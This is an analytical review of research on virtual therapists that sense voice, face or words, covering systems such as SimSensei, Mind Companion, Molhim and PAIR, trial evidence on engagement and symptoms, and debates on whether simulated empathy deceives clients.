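SimSensei, which researchers at the University of Southern California presented in 2014, was probably the first full example of a mental-health agent that watched, listened and responded in real time. Its animated interviewer, Ellie, talked with people for 15 to 25 minutes to detect signs of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), not to provide treatment. *SimSensei Demonstration* (Morency, Stratou and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a decision-support tool that would give clinicians measurements of behaviour alongside the usual questionnaires.

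The perception system tracked smile intensity, head position, gaze direction, voice quality, how much the person spoke, and the strength or absence of expressions such as anger, disgust and joy. These measurements served as possible indicators of distress. The software controlling Ellie's body also used them to help with turn-taking and with nonverbal feedback, such as nods while the person talked.

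The system used rules to choose Ellie's follow-up questions, based on the person's words and how long the person had spoken, as Morbini, DeVault and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk*. In their example, Ellie asks about recent changes in behaviour or thoughts, the person answers only "Yes", and Ellie says "Can you tell me about that?" When the person then describes nightmares and trouble eating, she says "I'm sorry to hear that."

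SimSensei chose between "I'm sorry" and "that's great" based mainly on the average score of the person's words in a sentiment dictionary. So although it also measured the face and voice, it could still have replied cheerfully to a flat "I'm fine." Ellie had only about 100 prerecorded lines, 60 of which were main interview questions.

The project reached this automatic version in stages over two years, with more than 350 participants. The researchers recorded face-to-face interviews, then had hidden people operate Ellie, and finally let software take over. The earlier recordings provided examples for training the language software and for deciding how long Ellie should wait during a silence. Participants felt more rapport with the human-operated Ellie than with a face-to-face interviewer, according to Morency and colleagues, whereas the automatic version did not differ significantly from face-to-face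 interviews. (The same project produced well-known experiments on how much people disclose to a virtual interviewer.)

Ellie sensibly adjusts how long it waits before speaking. In one exchange, a person describing the effects of poor sleep pauses for a long time, Ellie begins a question, and the person starts talking again. Ellie says "I'm sorry please continue", and the system allows longer pauses for the rest of the interview. Morbini and colleagues designed it this way because some people pause longer than others.

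### What recent systems sense

Later systems have better language models and more lifelike faces than Ellie, but most of them sense less. All the systems below have a face on screen or in a headset:

| System | Words | Tone of voice | Client's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSensei | Yes | Yes | Yes, continuously |
| Mind Companion | Yes | No | No |
| Augmented-reality self-attachment app | Yes | No | No |
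| Molhim, for PTSD screening | Yes | No | One image per turn |
| Virtual-reality counsellor | Yes | No | Yes, but only to copy expressions |
| Tessa | Yes | Yes, for distress | Yes, for distress |

Mind Companion has an expressive face, but it uses an LLM to infer six emotions from the transcript, not from the client's face or tone of voice. To smooth out sudden changes, the system weights the new statement's score by 0.6 and the previous session score by 0.4, then adds them. If sadness stood at 0.1 and a new statement scores 0.6, the session score becomes 0.4. The avatar's expressions follow the sound of its own synthetic voice, and the software picks its gestures at random from prepared sequences.

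In a blind comparison, eleven mental health professionals rated Mind Companion's written replies well above those of human therapists in real sessions, 5.30 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale. But the raters read isolated replies and never saw the avatar, so the result is evidence only about the text. The therapists' replies in the wider dataset averaged 30 words, compared with 84 for the system, and a short remark that works well with a nod can seem inadequate in writing.

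The augmented-reality app in *Embodied Empathy* (Ye, Phang and colleagues, 2026) also detects the client's emotion from words alone. It supports self-attachment therapy, in which clients practise caring for an image of themselves as a child. A client uploads a childhood photo, and the app turns it into an animated child that can appear in the client's room through a phone camera. A text classifier changes the child's expression to match the client's emotion, while a virtual therapist stays calmer.

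*Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (Ozel, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) presents Molhim, which screens Saudi soldiers for PTSD. Its avatar wears traditional Saudi dress, and its speech recogniser handles Saudi Arabic. Once per turn, the system sends one webcam image to a vision-language model, which describes the person's general mood and engagement. A single image can easily catch a blink or a mouth halfway through a word. The researchers did not test how accurate these descriptions were, and sensibly kept them out of the screening score.

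Ten soldiers watched a therapist demonstrate Molhim but did not use it themselves. They rated it favourably overall and most often suggested faster responses and more natural speech in the Saudi dialect.

Tessa comes closest to SimSensei in what it senses. *A Framework for ECA-Based Psychotherapy*, by Patapati, Srinivasan and colleagues, describes separate programs that check the client's voice and video for distress while speech recognition produces a transcript. An LLM receives the combined analysis and writes the reply. The client presses a button to speak, which largely avoids having to guess when a turn has ended but makes the conversation less natural. The paper describes a demonstration but reports no results, so it gives no evidence that the distress checks are accurate or improve Tessa's replies.

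### Nods, gaze and late smiles

Backchannels have to arrive while the client is talking, so an agent that waits for a finished transcript is too late. Tessa triggers them from short pieces of live audio. *Souffleur* (2026), a general voice assistant, limits its agent to "Mm." or "Go on." while the speaker is mid-thought. Timing also affects what a backchannel means. A "mm-hm" halfway through a story encourages the client to continue, but right after "everyone would be better off without me" it could sound like agreement.

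Gaze also helps people take turns. Bayrak and colleagues cite older research showing that speakers tend to look at the listener when they are ready to let the other person talk and look away when they want to keep talking. An agent can therefore wait while a silent client looks away, and look at the client after asking a question. On a laptop the signal is less clear, because a client who looks at the agent's eyes on the screen is not looking into the camera.

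Copying expressions is riskier because the copy always comes late. Gomez and colleagues' counsellor mirrors smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching after about two to four seconds. The software waits for most expressions to hold steady so that it doesn't copy every twitch. If a client smiles at the memory of a holiday and then says that it was the last one before the divorce, the counsellor could return the smile just as the client mentions the divorce.

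In their experiment, each participant met four versions of the counsellor, with and without mirroring and with neutral or empathic wording. Average empathy ratings were:

| | No mirroring | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 42.00 | 46.75 |
| Empathic wording | 50.90 | 51.70 |

Empathic wording had a significant effect, but mirroring did not. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from mirroring. Gomez and colleagues did not vary the delay, so they can't say whether faster mirroring would have worked better or whether late smiles did harm.

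The 16 people who tried the self-attachment app gave more direct evidence that a wrong expression can be jarring. Some liked seeing the child's mood change with their own, but one described the child's sudden, intense fear as "weird and unexpected". Ye and colleagues point out that a mildly worried client might be upset to watch their childhood self panic, and suggest a button for reporting a mismatched expression.

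An animated face can also be a net disadvantage. Ten people with psychological training tried EmoCBT and a generic agent, and on average they rated the voice-only versions slightly higher for trust than the versions with a virtual human (7.5 against 7.05 out of 10). One participant found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues used different commercial products for the two formats, so the voices and timing may also have differed.

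### Placing the crisis check

A virtual therapist has to check for signs of suicide risk or psychosis without making every reply too slow. It is safest to finish the check before the agent speaks. If a reply would otherwise start after 1 second and a check started at the same time takes 2, the client waits an extra second on every turn, including the many turns about work or sleep. A smaller model could shorten the wait, but it might miss more of these signs.

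Mind Companion runs the safety check in parallel with the reply, so it adds no delay. If the check detects suicidal intent, the system ends the conversation, shows crisis numbers and blocks further use until a clinician has reviewed the case. If it detects signs of active delusions or mania, the system gives a fixed message saying that talking to the AI may not be helpful right now. But the full analysis takes about two seconds, so the agent may already be speaking when the warning arrives. Kamber and colleagues did not test how well the safety system works.

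Molhim instead makes safety a stage of the conversation. After the greeting, it asks how the person is and moves to a crisis-support stage if there are signs of immediate risk. The LLM that writes the reply also selects the next stage, so the decision needs no extra model call. But if that LLM misreads a statement, the mistake can affect both the reply and the safety decision.

GPT-Live's safeguards can act while it is talking. OpenAI says that they can steer the model towards a safer answer, display crisis resources or end the conversation. This avoids a wait before the first word, but the client may hear part of a harmful sentence before the system stops it. Some of the surrounding safety software also depends on the reconstructed messages that Uberti and Malkani describe. Waiting for a reliable transcript delays those checks, while acting on a provisional one risks using the wrong words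 or even the wrong speaker. (How often chatbots fail in actual crises is a separate question from where the check sits.)

### Products on the market in late 2026

ChatGPT Voice is a mass-market general assistant, not a virtual therapist. Now powered by GPT-Live, it takes in the sound of a person's voice and not only a transcript. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

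OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* page for developers lists audio and text as the model's inputs and outputs, so a counselling app built on it alone could not read the client's face. The page does not list a separate emotion score. GPT-Live can respond to tone, but a developer who wants a record such as "low arousal, possible sadness" would need to ask for it or add another recogniser. When GPT-Live arrived in ChatGPT in July 2026, it did not support video, although users could still switch to older voice modes that did. The earlier tests of multimodal models showed that a model that accepts video may still not read emotion reliably.

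According to OpenAI's launch material for developers, the language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. This is encouraging, but it is a customer's result published in the seller's announcement, and a learner searching for a word may pause differently from a therapy client deciding whether to mention a divorce.

These documents cover only one supplier, and other counselling apps may use a microphone or camera differently. Research prototypes are also easy to mistake for products. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa project, backed by a 24-person study, that combines tone of voice, heart rate and text. The company behind Woebot, a text-based therapy chatbot that had served over 1.5 million people, announced in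 June 2025 that it was closing the consumer service.

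## Effects on engagement, disclosure and symptoms

A trial that compares a virtual therapist with no treatment can show whether the whole program helps, but not whether the benefit came from the agent's face, its words or its reading of the client's emotions. To find that out, researchers have to change one of these and keep the others the same. They have done this several times for expressions and appearance, but hardly ever for emotion sensing.

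### Warm expressions and nods

*A randomised controlled test of emotional attributes of a virtual coach* (Wei, Freeman and Rovira, 2023) tested a coach's facial expressions and nodding on 120 people with a fear of heights. Each used a virtual-reality headset to meet a coach with a woman's face and voice. For about four minutes, the coach explained why heights frighten people and asked questions, which participants answered from an on-screen menu. The coach had a warm expression for half the participants and a neutral face for the rest, and she nodded at half of each group. An actor had recorded the expressions in advance, so they didn't depend on how the participant felt.

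Participants then filled in the Virtual Therapist Alliance Scale, which has 17 statements such as "The virtual coach gave me new perspectives on my troubles". Each scores from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 68. The average totals were:

| | No nods | Nods |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | 40.1 | 46.2 |
| Warm face | 47.8 | 50.5 |

After Wei and colleagues removed two extreme outliers, warm expressions raised the score by 7.44 points (95% confidence interval 3.25 to 11.62) and nods raised it by 4.36 (0.21 to 8.58), though the result for nods only just reached significance. The experimenter met every participant and knew which version of the coach each would get, which may have affected the ratings.

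Nods also made the treatment seem more credible and raised participants' expectations of improvement, by about two points each on scales from 3 to 27. Warm expressions had neither effect. Wei and colleagues suggest that nodding made the coach seem to be listening. Both behaviours led participants to rate the coach's voice as warmer, although the experiment varied only the face and head. Users' ratings of a synthetic voice may therefore partly reflect the animation that accompanies it.

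Participants then had to walk out along a virtual glass-floored walkway high above the ground, and 82 completed the task. Neither the coach's warm expressions nor its nods affected how far they walked or how long they hesitated. This was their first exposure to virtual heights and came after only a few minutes with the coach, so it is a weak test of whether a warmer coach improves treatment. But it was the only part of the experiment that measured participants' behavior rather than their opinions of the coach.

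### Which part of the alliance predicts improvement?

Miloff, Carlbring and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Alliance Toward Embodied Virtual Therapists in the Era of Automated Treatments*, developed the alliance scale with 70 people who were afraid of spiders. In a single session of virtual-reality exposure therapy, participants faced virtual spiders while a recorded voice instructed and encouraged them. Some also saw the virtual therapist as a moving hologram during the introduction.

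The answers fell into two groups. Five statements mostly concerned the therapist's manner, such as whether it seemed friendly, warm and supportive. The other twelve concerned shared goals, help with the tasks and the feeling that the therapist was present. Scores on the twelve statements correlated at .33 with how much participants' fear fell between the end of treatment and a follow-up three or six months later, compared with .08 for the five about manner.

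The difference between these correlations fell just short of significance (p = .07), and neither group of statements predicted improvement immediately after treatment. Participants also rated the therapist's manner very highly, including 3.81 out of 4 for friendliness, so the scores had little variation that could correlate with improvement. Miloff and colleagues cite an insomnia program in which only the bond predicted improvement. Still, their own results resemble those from internet therapy with human support, where agreement on tasks predicted outcomes better than the bond did.

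This makes the 7.44 points in the heights experiment hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues report only the total score, which gives equal weight to "I experienced the virtual therapist as warm" and "The presence of the virtual therapist helped me achieve my goals". A warm face could raise the total mainly through statements like the first.

The spider study also shows that people can feel understood by a program that senses very little. The virtual therapist played recorded comments based on each person's progress and fear ratings. Participants rated it only 1.41 out of 4 for interacting with them, but 2.73 for understanding their fears.

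### Animation over two weeks

*Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues, 2025) tested AirHeart, an app in which a virtual coach teaches short CBT lessons, with 209 college students. The students used the app about every other day for two weeks. The researchers randomly gave each student an animated or motionless coach, and a version with or without the option to answer aloud.

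Students with the animated coach rated the app much more highly:

| Average rating | Animated | Motionless |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use and satisfaction | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| Arrangement of information | 31.0 | 17.3 |
| Usefulness | 32.2 | 22.2 |

Their symptoms did not improve more, however. Across all four groups, average depression scores fell from 6.35 to 5.5 on a 0–24 scale, and stress and rumination also fell slightly. Neither animation nor spoken answers significantly affected any of these changes. Every group had the app, so the trial can't show that the app caused the small overall improvement. The students' symptoms were also mild on average, which left limited room for one version to outperform another.

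The ratings probably overstate what good animation adds, because the motionless coach spoke with a blank face and a closed or frozen mouth, and some students may have thought the app was broken. The spoken version was a poor test of conversation, since some students complained that the coach's answers didn't depend on what they said. Of the 170 who suggested improvements, 102 mentioned the robotic voice or interaction.

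### A doctor, a cat or a ball

Changing the agent's appearance produced a similar split between liking and mood. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like*, Zhang, Wang and Peng (2026) had 42 students in China talk about their stress with a virtual doctor that took three forms: a woman in a clinician's role, a cat, and a sphere with eyes and hands. The same GPT-4 model generated the words for all three, with the same instructions and settings.

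The cat got the highest ratings on all six scales, including competence. Students looked at its face sooner and for longer, and their heart-rate patterns suggested they were more relaxed with it. But changes in their positive and negative moods did not differ significantly between the three versions.

The experiment included only one design of each kind, so the students may have liked this particular cat rather than animal therapists in general. Zhang and colleagues didn't record how quickly each version replied. They also excluded people with a history of diagnosed psychiatric disorders, and clients in serious distress might respond differently to a cat therapist.

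### Switching emotion sensing on and off

None of these agents used the client's voice or face to decide how to respond. Arjmand and colleagues tested a humanoid robot that did, in an experiment that Stacchio and colleagues summarise. The robot interviewed 18 people about times they had been in pain. For one group, a language model used each participant's words and the main emotions on their face to produce a reply with suitable head movements and expressions. For the other group, the robot gave only brief neutral signals that it was listening. A hidden person operated part of the system.

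Participants rated the first robot higher for empathy, trust, alliance and understanding. But that robot both had more information about them and behaved more empathically. A robot that didn't read participants' faces and told everyone "that sounds painful" might have been rated just as highly, since everyone was describing pain.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* gives some reason to suspect that people can feel understood by a system that often misreads their emotions. Twenty people each had two conversations with a proactive robot and reported how they felt. The software's analysis of their faces matched these reports only 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, while its analysis of their words matched 45% of the time. Yet users rated the robot's empathy at 4.0 out of 5 after the first conversation and 3.9 after the second, and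 their average agreement that it understood their emotions rose from 3.6 to 4.0.

The face readings may not have influenced the conversation. The instructions for generating the dialogue gave the language model a topic, a role and an emotion to evoke, but included no field for the user's expression. The study also had no version without sensing for comparison. It does show that people can find an agent empathic even when its face recognition is close to chance.

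Gomez and colleagues' mirroring experiment came closer to the necessary comparison and found no significant effect on perceived empathy. But mirroring is only one way to use a face reading, and switching it off also makes the agent less expressive.

The earlier tests that removed emotional information from a model's input compared only its replies, not how clients responded to them. Experiments that have clients talk to the same agent and vary only its emotion sensing are hard to find, especially ones that also follow clients' symptoms for weeks.

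### Do people tell a computer more?

A counsellor can help only with problems that the client reveals. The best-known evidence that a virtual interviewer might make this easier comes from the SimSensei project, in work by Lucas and colleagues (2014). People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being evaluated and more willing to disclose things and express sadness than people who believed a human operator was involved, according to the summary by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*.

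This effect depends on what people believe about the listener, so the program doesn't need to recognise emotion to produce it. Emotion sensing could weaken it. If people speak more freely because they think nobody is judging them, a notice that software is analysing their face might make them more guarded, as might a notice that a clinician will read the transcript. A test of emotion sensing therefore has to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of better-informed replies.

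The SimSensei results on rapport, which favoured the human-operated Ellie, are compatible with this finding despite the apparent conflict. A hidden operator can choose better responses, and a person who thinks the listener is a computer can still feel safer. This combination is useful in an experiment, but a product cannot offer it without deceiving users about who is listening.

Not everyone prefers confiding in software, and the preference can depend on the problem. In interviews for a two-week study of PAIR, an emotional-support agent, some users said they had told it private things they would hesitate to tell other people. Others preferred people for more serious concerns. Rostami, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support*, surveyed 102 students after demonstrating a virtual counsellor. About 59% said they would use AI support if it were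 free, and 55% preferred a human therapist. The students had only watched the demonstration, so they were predicting how they would respond to using such a system.

Even when a client discloses more, the benefit depends on what happens next. One PAIR user said writing a problem down made it feel smaller, but a paper diary might have done the same. Another client might reveal something painful and get a generic suggestion in return.

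### PAIR, a two-week field study

Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied 19 people who used the agent at home for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. Twenty-four had enrolled, but five withdrew. The participants were aged 18 to 33, and none was in psychological or psychiatric treatment.

A user of PAIR begins by describing an event. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then assesses how the event might have affected the user, for example whether they could control it. From this it estimates the user's emotional state and chooses a strategy, such as changing the situation or looking at it differently. A conversation of about ten turns follows. PAIR speaks in a tone chosen to suit the strategy, changes the colour on the screen, and animates an avatar whose pulse slows when the aim is to calm the user.

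PAIR communicates through several channels but infers emotion from words alone. Users typed their descriptions in about 80% of sessions. When they spoke, software transcribed their speech before the model processed it, which removed their tone of voice.

Before and after each conversation, users rated their own emotions on nine-point scales without seeing PAIR's estimates. The ratings before the conversation compared with those estimates as follows:

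| Scale | Correlation with the user's rating | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .68 | 1.20 |
| Dominance | .54 | 1.30 |
| Arousal | .24 | 1.65 |

For valence, averaging dictionary ratings of the user's words gave a correlation of .32. The same language model without the special reasoning steps reached .64, and the reasoning steps added only .04. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a language model that could process the whole story.

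Quan and colleagues attribute the poor arousal estimates partly to the lack of cues from voice, face and body. That is plausible, and eight participants said that PAIR misjudged the intensity of their feelings. But adding voice input might not solve the problem, because the estimates from El-Tawil and colleagues' voice model barely tracked the arousal that speakers reported.

#### Feeling understood without an accurate estimate

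Users' ratings of how well PAIR understood them averaged 5.45 out of 7 and were almost uncorrelated with the size of its errors (the 95% confidence interval included zero for all three scales). Users never saw the numbers, so they judged PAIR by its conversation. Fourteen of the 19 users valued its clarifying and follow-up questions, and users described feeling understood when it acknowledged their emotion before giving advice.

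Users could correct PAIR when they felt poorly understood. Their corrections often concerned facts, PAIR's memory or an unsuitable suggestion. Valence fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions with a correction, but rose by 0.56 in sessions without one. A misunderstanding may have made people feel worse, or people who were having a bad day may have been harder to satisfy.

Within the range of errors PAIR made, a more accurate estimate did not noticeably make users feel better understood. This does not show that accuracy is useless, because PAIR's valence estimates were fairly good and very large errors may have been too rare to affect the results. A developer with limited time might do better to improve the questions and the memory, since 12 participants said PAIR had forgotten things.

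#### Did the conversations improve mood?

Average valence rose by 0.53 points over a session. It rose by 1.34 points in sessions that began with low valence and fell by 0.11 in those that began with high valence. The study had no control group, and this pattern would appear to some extent even if PAIR did nothing. People who open an app at a particularly bad moment often feel better a few minutes later, and those who begin in an unusually good mood often feel slightly worse. Users started 55% of the sessions themselves, outside the scheduled morning and evening check-ins.

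Quan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that telling the story may itself have helped. They found no detectable difference in mood improvement between PAIR's four types of strategy. This gives no sign that the particular advice mattered much, but it doesn't prove that the strategies were equally good, because PAIR chose the strategy to suit the event. A comparison with a plain diary would be more informative.

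#### What the usage log could not show

Participants averaged 57.5 sessions each, at a steady rate over the two weeks. The study scheduled daily check-ins and paid participants up to $80 depending on completion, which makes this level of use less impressive. The median session lasted less than three minutes.

The descriptions that users gave also became 3.4% shorter each day, which makes them about 36% shorter by day 14. Over the same period, average ratings of helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Some users had learned that a few words and a follow-up question were enough. Another shared less because the advice had become repetitive. Message lengths alone can't distinguish the two. (One participant missed talking to PAIR after the study, and heavy use can also signal dependence, which raises separate clinical concerns.)

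### Do voice and avatar agents reduce symptoms more than text?

The most frequently cited evidence that AI conversational agents reduce distress is a meta-analysis by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*. It combined 15 randomised trials with 1,744 participants. In the trials that measured distress, people who used an agent improved more than people in the control groups, with an effect size (g) of 0.70. This measure expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The effect size was 0.83 for voice or multimodal agents and 0.67 for text agents.

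The gap of 0.16 comes from comparing different trials. Each trial randomly assigned people to an agent or a control group, but none of these comparisons assigned them to voice or text versions of the same agent. The five trials in the voice or multimodal category had little in common:

| Agent | Participants | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A voice agent used with video consultations | 20 older adults with Parkinson's disease | 5 months |
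| Replika, a companion app | 417 college students | 20 minutes |
| XiaoE, a CBT chatbot | 148 students with symptoms of depression | 1 week |
| Pepper, a robot | 33 care-home residents | 2 weeks |
| XiaoNan, a CBT chatbot | 83 students with symptoms of depression | 16 weeks |

Who took part seems to matter much more than whether the agent used voice or text. Li and colleagues found a g of 1.07 for people with diagnosed conditions or raised symptoms and 0.11 for everyone else. Three of the five voice or multimodal trials involved people with conditions or symptoms, compared with five of the ten text trials. If this were the only difference, and every trial counted equally, the voice or multimodal trials would average about 0.10 higher than the text trials, which is more than half of the reported gap. The calculation is crude, partly because not all 15 trials measured distress, but it shows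 how easily such a gap can arise without any benefit from voice.

The significance test that Li and colleagues report, F(2, 19) = 3.655, p = .045, also has a problem. A test of whether two groups differ has one degree of freedom in the first position, not two. The reported figures fit a test of whether both groups' effects are zero, which could be significant even if voice and text worked equally well. The results also varied widely between trials (I² = 95%, meaning chance explains very little of the variation), so a gap of 0.16 is unlikely to be reliable.

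"Multimodal" in this meta-analysis also describes how people can communicate with the agent, and doesn't mean that the agent recognises emotion from the voice or face. Later papers tend to lose this distinction when they cite the result. *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status*, a later review, concludes that systems combining text and voice are more effective than text-only systems. Rostami and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' result as part of the rationale for their avatar, though they add that richer interaction doesn't by itself establish that a treatment works.

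The evidence that richer interaction helps is weaker within a single trial. Six and colleagues varied animation and spoken answers, and neither significantly affected symptoms.

### Trials of whole programs

An early trial of an embodied agent for CBT shows how the choice of participants can make a program look more effective than it is. Suganuma, Sakamoto and Shimoyama (2018), in *An Embodied Conversational Agent for Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, added an agent with typed conversation to SABORI, a Japanese self-help program. Over a month, users' average distress score fell from 23.58 to 21.56, while the control group's rose from 23.76 to 23.97.

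The researchers did not randomise the groups. Of 559 people who agreed to use the program, they analysed only the 191 who used it on more than 15 days and returned the final questionnaire. The 263 controls were people who had wanted to use it but couldn't take part that month. People who keep up a self-help program for weeks may differ from others in motivation or free time, and those who felt worse may have stopped. The trial also compared the whole program with nothing, so even with comparable groups it wouldn't show what the agent added.

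Kuta and colleagues ran a better-controlled trial, randomly assigning 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind (a therapy app), ChatGPT or no intervention. ChatMind guides users through solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on small practical steps towards a goal. The ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbot groups could use voice or text.

On the main depression questionnaire, both groups improved more than the untreated group, with effect sizes of 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The two groups barely differed from each other. Neither app had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either app, with only 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, but its results give no reason to prefer the specialised one.

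The trial gives no reason to prefer voice over text either. Participants chose whether to speak or type, so any difference between speakers and typists might reflect the kind of person who likes to speak. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and people who get nothing may rate their progress less generously.

Text chatbots provide a rough benchmark. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that the first trial of Woebot, among college students, found an effect size of about 0.44 on depression compared with written information, and no significant effect on anxiety. The trial lasted two weeks, and the conversations were typed and mostly scripted. The participants and control groups differ too much to rank the programs, but the newer trial shows no obvious jump in benefit from a far more fluent model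 with a voice.

It is unclear how long such improvements last. Rostami and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants, which found that conversational agents had short-term benefits for depression, anxiety and stress, but that these were not consistently maintained at longer follow-ups.

### More use without more benefit

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomised 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use either a chat-based app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook for six weeks. Both covered the same CBT lessons and exercises, but the app delivered them through conversation and also let people chat freely about their feelings.

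People used the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and for 3.8 times as long, but the app did not reduce anxiety or depression more than the workbook did. This negative result is more convincing because the research team included employees of Limbic, the company that makes the app, and had predicted a greater reduction in symptoms.

One likely explanation is that talking through an exercise takes longer than reading it, so more time in the app does not necessarily mean more therapy. Some of the extra time may also have gone into free conversation, which can be pleasant without teaching a skill. Someone who has already learned an exercise may gain little by discussing it again.

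Symptoms can also affect engagement, because people may open an app more often when they feel worse. Li and colleagues describe studies in which heavier users improved more, and another with mixed results, but such comparisons can't separate the effect of using an agent from the reasons for using it. In McFadyen and colleagues' most encouraging finding, anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions, but those people may have been more motivated from the start.

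Completing more sessions didn't bring a clear advantage in the ChatMind trial either. About 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, yet the two groups' symptoms changed by similar amounts. A program can't help someone who never opens it, but extra time spent using it is worthwhile only if it brings the client some benefit.

### A trial that isolates emotion sensing

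A useful trial would give everyone the same virtual therapist, with the same language model, face, voice and course of treatment, and vary only the emotional information that reaches the model. Researchers have isolated single components of chatbots before. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a double-blind trial in which 81 people used a version of Woebot with generative AI and 79 used one with fixed rules.

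There is also a precedent for varying what an agent takes in. In a study of exposure therapy for social anxiety, listed in the review *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, ter Heijden and Brinkman compared three ways of controlling a virtual conversation. One chose responses only by how long the patient had spoken, while the other two recognised keywords. The equivalent for emotion would need three groups:

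| Group | Emotional information given to the model |
|---|---|
| Words only | None beyond the transcript |
| Real estimates | Estimates from the client's own voice and face |
| Shuffled estimates | Estimates from another client at a similar point in treatment |

The camera and microphone would stay on in all three groups so that clients felt equally watched. Clients would need to know in advance that the program might receive someone else's estimates. Safety checks would have to use each client's own words and recordings throughout.

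The shuffled group is the control that Haydarov and colleagues' prompt experiment lacked. If real and shuffled estimates improve on words alone by the same amount, the benefit comes from talking more about feelings, and a developer could get it by adding one line to the prompt. If real estimates do better than shuffled ones, accurate sensing matters. If shuffled estimates do worse than words alone, wrong readings are harmful, and a recogniser must be reasonably accurate to be better than using none.

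Such a trial would have to be large. Each group needs roughly 16/d² people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations, for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. An effect of 0.44, like that of the first Woebot trial, requires about 83 people per group. But that trial compared an entire chatbot with written information, and one component will probably add much less. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 400 per group, and 0.1 about 1,600, before allowing for dropouts. The sensing experiments so far have had around 20 participants in total.

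Researchers could start with a cheaper test that randomly switches the estimates on or off for each of a client's sessions. With as many sessions as the PAIR study and similar variation in mood, they could detect a difference of about 0.2 points on the nine-point valence scale. They could also ask clients after each session whether they felt understood and had said what they wanted to say. This design can't measure lasting changes in symptoms, because each client would receive both versions, but it could show within a few weeks whether a larger trial is worth running.

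## Simulated empathy and whether it deceives

Clients can feel understood by a program that senses little or misjudges their emotions, as happened in the spider study and with PAIR. Whether such programs deceive their clients is a separate question from whether they have empathy. An actor playing a dying character can make an audience cry without deceiving anyone. A virtual therapist deceives a client if it leads the client to believe something false, for example that it worries about them between sessions.

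### The machine shares no feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that AI cannot provide empathy in medical care. Their argument has four steps:

1. Clinical empathy means imagining how a particular situation feels to a particular patient, guided by emotions that resonate with the patient's own.
2. Patients benefit when they sense that a clinician is following them in this way. They disclose more, are more likely to stick to treatment, and cope better with bad news.
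3. An AI system can only infer a patient's state from the outside, by applying rules or learned patterns to what the patient says and does.
4. Inference of this kind is not resonance, so an AI system can't give patients the empathy that helps them.

They accept that AI may become good at recognising emotions, but point out that psychopathic patients are good at this too.

The argument's weak point is the link between the benefits of empathy and emotional resonance. The cited studies measured how much empathy patients perceived in human clinicians, so they can't show whether a convincing imitation would have the same effect.

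Montemayor and colleagues also deny that their argument depends on machines lacking inner experience. They say someone who empathizes needs no special inner sensation, but must follow the other person's emotional shifts out of a motive to help. They argue that AI has no such motive, so its help is caring only by accident. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that empathy is rooted in biological resonance. A developer could also reply that a program trained and tested to help people doesn't help them by accident, though this reliability wouldn't amount to caring.

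Beyond the argument about what machines lack, Montemayor and colleagues argue that simulated empathy is manipulative, because it triggers social responses in patients when nobody is attuned to them. They also worry that health systems short of money will use the word "empathy" to justify replacing staff, and that patients will come to expect less from people. They would accept a "smart journal" that gives competent patients feedback on their emotions, provided nobody calls it empathy.

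### Care that costs nothing

The psychologist Anat Perry raises a different objection in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), about what people can learn from receiving empathy. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which Perry co-wrote, sets out the premises. Empathy takes time and emotional effort, and people have a limited supply of both, so they give more empathy to those they are close to. Someone who receives it can therefore conclude that they matter to the giver. A language model has no such limit and would respond just as warmly to anyone else, so a client can't tell from its warmth whether they matter.

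Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) extends the argument to the future. Genuine empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, because a friend who sits up with you through a bad night will probably help next time too. Automated empathy gives much weaker grounds for that expectation.

This argument applies less neatly to therapists, who are paid to listen and try to be attentive to every client. Their empathy is weaker evidence than a friend's that someone is especially important to them. It is still some evidence, because an hour spent with one client can't go to another. A virtual therapist may well be available next week, but only if the company keeps it running. Woebot's users lost access when the company shut down the app.

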